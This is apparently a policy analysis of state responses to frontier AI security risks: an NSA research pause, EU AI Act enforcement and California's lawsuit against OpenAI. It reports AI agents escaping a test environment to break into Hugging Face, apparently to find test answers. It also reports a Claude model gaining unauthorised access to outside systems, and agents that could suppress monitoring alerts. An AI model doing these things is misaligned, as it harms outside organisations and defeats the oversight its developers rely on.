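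The case for slowing down is that weaknesses take time to repair after they are found. Some devices have encryption built into hardware that their owners can't update, as the NSA pointed out, and even Anthropic and OpenAI need months to move their own systems. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work. This partly addresses Goldwasser's argument, because research meant to warn defenders could help an adversary who would otherwise have needed much longer. If an attack requires a frontier model and enormous computing power, only a few companies can currently develop it, so a pause by three of them could give defenders more time than a pause by three universities.

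The amount of time is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap is the same in cryptography, two months would be about two-thirds of it. But the estimates concern the models' general abilities, and a Chinese laboratory would still have to decide to look for the same weaknesses.

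A short pause on research into attacks against older, widely used encryption seems defensible if companies and agencies use the time to replace it. A pause that also covered post-quantum methods would be a mistake, because the replacement depends on those methods being sound. The public does not know which kind of pause the NSA requested.

Another reason to want outside scrutiny of the NSA's judgment is that the agency breaks codes, so it has a conflict of interest when it decides who may study them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, it may have wanted to keep using them against foreign targets, and a pause would have protected that ability as well as the public. He offers no evidence that this happened.

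### What the developers asked for in the same weeks

The developers were asking for public rules while the NSA was making private requests. Axios reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had appealed for AI regulation. VandeHei mentioned the appeal four days later, noting that the companies still "police themselves". Unlike a confidential request, public rules would bind competitors equally and let companies know in advance what officials expect.

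OpenAI had already made a more specific proposal. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

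Such limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers can calculate without designing a new test for every skill.

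Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training could make a model much more capable while hardly changing its perplexity.

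The cryptography findings illustrate Kaplan's objection. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well, yet one could be far better at attacking encryption because its developer had trained it more heavily on mathematics. The difference would show up in tests of particular dangerous skills, but a limit on perplexity would treat the two models alike.

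## European and Californian action after AI agents broke into outside systems

The European Commission and California relied on published law when they acted against frontier developers on security grounds in 2026, whereas the NSA made its requests in private. The Commission is using the EU's AI Act, and California has sued OpenAI in state court.

Europe and California both responded to incidents during the summer. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's complaint alleges that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said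 the agents had accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for answers to the test. Anthropic disclosed that, during its own tests, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

### The Commission's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. Companies that make the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyber offence. They must also secure their models and report serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

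The Commission can start by requesting information, which the company must provide. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that if the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the source code, the weights and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. In the United States, CAISI also tests unreleased models, but only with the developers' agreement.

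The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter 2026 level of $16.8 billion for four quarters, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it formally opens a case. There must be preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. This is the European power that most resembles the June export order, but the Commission would have to base its decision on duties published in advance.

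### What the Commission has asked

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told it about the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it had sent questions to some makers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

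On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the AI Act, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

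It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October and adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. But the topics Virkkunen listed in October, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), were much the same as those she had described in August.

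Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, when Stanciuc described the plans. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Those replies are not public, and neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

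### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during a test. OpenAI and Anthropic could use this argument, but neither is known to have made it publicly.

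An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the incident had affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Virkkunen went further, telling Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

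Scannell's argument is stronger for models that are not yet on the market, because a break-in during a test does not turn the test into a product launch, even if it proves that the test went badly wrong. The argument may be harder for OpenAI to use, because its agents reportedly ran on both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released to the public on 9 July. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had misjudged the risks of a model already on the market, without having to treat the escape itself as a launch. Whether this would also work against Anthropic depends on which model it was testing. Bot Mutiny describes that model only as "recent".

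Both companies could also object that the Hugging Face break-in, at least, happened before the Commission had enforcement powers. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied in July, and that it has five years after a breach to impose a fine. No court has ruled on the timing objection or the exemption for testing.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His office had announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and commercial arms.

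Bonta's first main claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about its safety. His second is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. He argues that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

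According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the gap between them is better evidence of the alleged deception than the break-in is, because a company can have an accident without lying about its safety.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, or $5 billion if it instead counted one for each of a million people whom OpenAI had misled.

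OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He cited OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office.

OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic also disclosed break-ins and California is not known to have sued it. But other companies' accidents are no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own. Bonta also cites OpenAI's publications as evidence, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers might respond by publishing less, but that would also be risky because Bonta's complaint covers undisclosed incidents.

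### Rights before the Commission and in court

OpenAI and Anthropic would have more formal protection in a Commission case than Anthropic had when it received the June order. The California column below describes ordinary civil procedure because the lawsuit is only a few weeks old.

| | European Commission | California court |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, which also investigates | A judge who had no part in the investigation |
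| Chance to respond | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes | Motions to dismiss, a written answer and, if the case continues, a trial |
| Access to evidence | Documents mentioned in the findings; approved outside lawyers and experts can see most of the remaining file | Each side can demand documents and testimony from the other |
| Urgent restrictions | The Commission can impose them itself | The state must persuade a judge |
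| Review | EU courts | California's appeal courts |

PPC Land reported that a draft of the EU rules gave companies only 14 days to answer findings. The three-week deadline is still short for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves, but a company can ask for more time. A bigger disadvantage is that a company cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it has to answer the first requests without knowing what evidence the Commission has.

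Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* also gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU law on product inspections. That law generally lets a company respond before an authority restricts its product, except in an emergency. The Commission, like the Pentagon, could therefore act before hearing from a company if it claimed urgency.

The Commission can also settle a case by making the company's commitments legally binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them. Anthropic also made commitments to Lutnick in June, but no published procedure governed how he would judge whether it had kept them.

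### How much leverage Brussels and California have

The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A developer could avoid EU rules by leaving, but it would lose its European customers to rivals that stayed. The threat of a fine is also credible, because a company that wants to keep selling in Europe could not easily refuse to pay.

Blocking a model that finds software flaws would hurt Europe too, because European defenders would lose access to it. Macron sought access to the best American models in June, and Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe. The Commission is therefore more likely to use fines and required changes than a ban, unless it thinks a model is an immediate danger.

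The AI Office also has few staff for the work. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office and held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. Even with the panel's help, the office may struggle to check technical claims by companies that know their models far better than it does.

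California has leverage over AI companies that work in the state. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it cannot escape the state's courts by withdrawing a product, and the EU's exemption for testing does not apply in California. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before selling them, which would affect its products everywhere. But Bonta must first persuade the court that consumer-protection and nuisance law covers such tests, and OpenAI can contest both that claim and the facts for years.

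Other states can bring similar cases, so a developer that settles with one state may still have to defend itself in another. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users, also alleging deceptive practices and a public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

### Has Washington taken the companies' side?

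The US government is not known to have commented publicly on the Commission's inquiries or California's lawsuit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it opposes international AI regulation, which it says would hurt innovation, and that Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. This general disagreement over regulation gives OpenAI and Anthropic reason to hope for American support, but it does not show that they have asked for or received any.

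The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Axios reported that the commission had sent them formal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents. The administration would find it awkward to call the European questions unreasonable while its own regulator was asking about similar matters.

Washington would be more likely to intervene if the Commission demanded a model's weights. The White House had already objected to British testers getting new models before American testers did, and the Commission can legally compel access that the British could only request. If the Commerce Department restricted exports of a model whose weights the Commission had demanded, the developer might be unable to comply with both.
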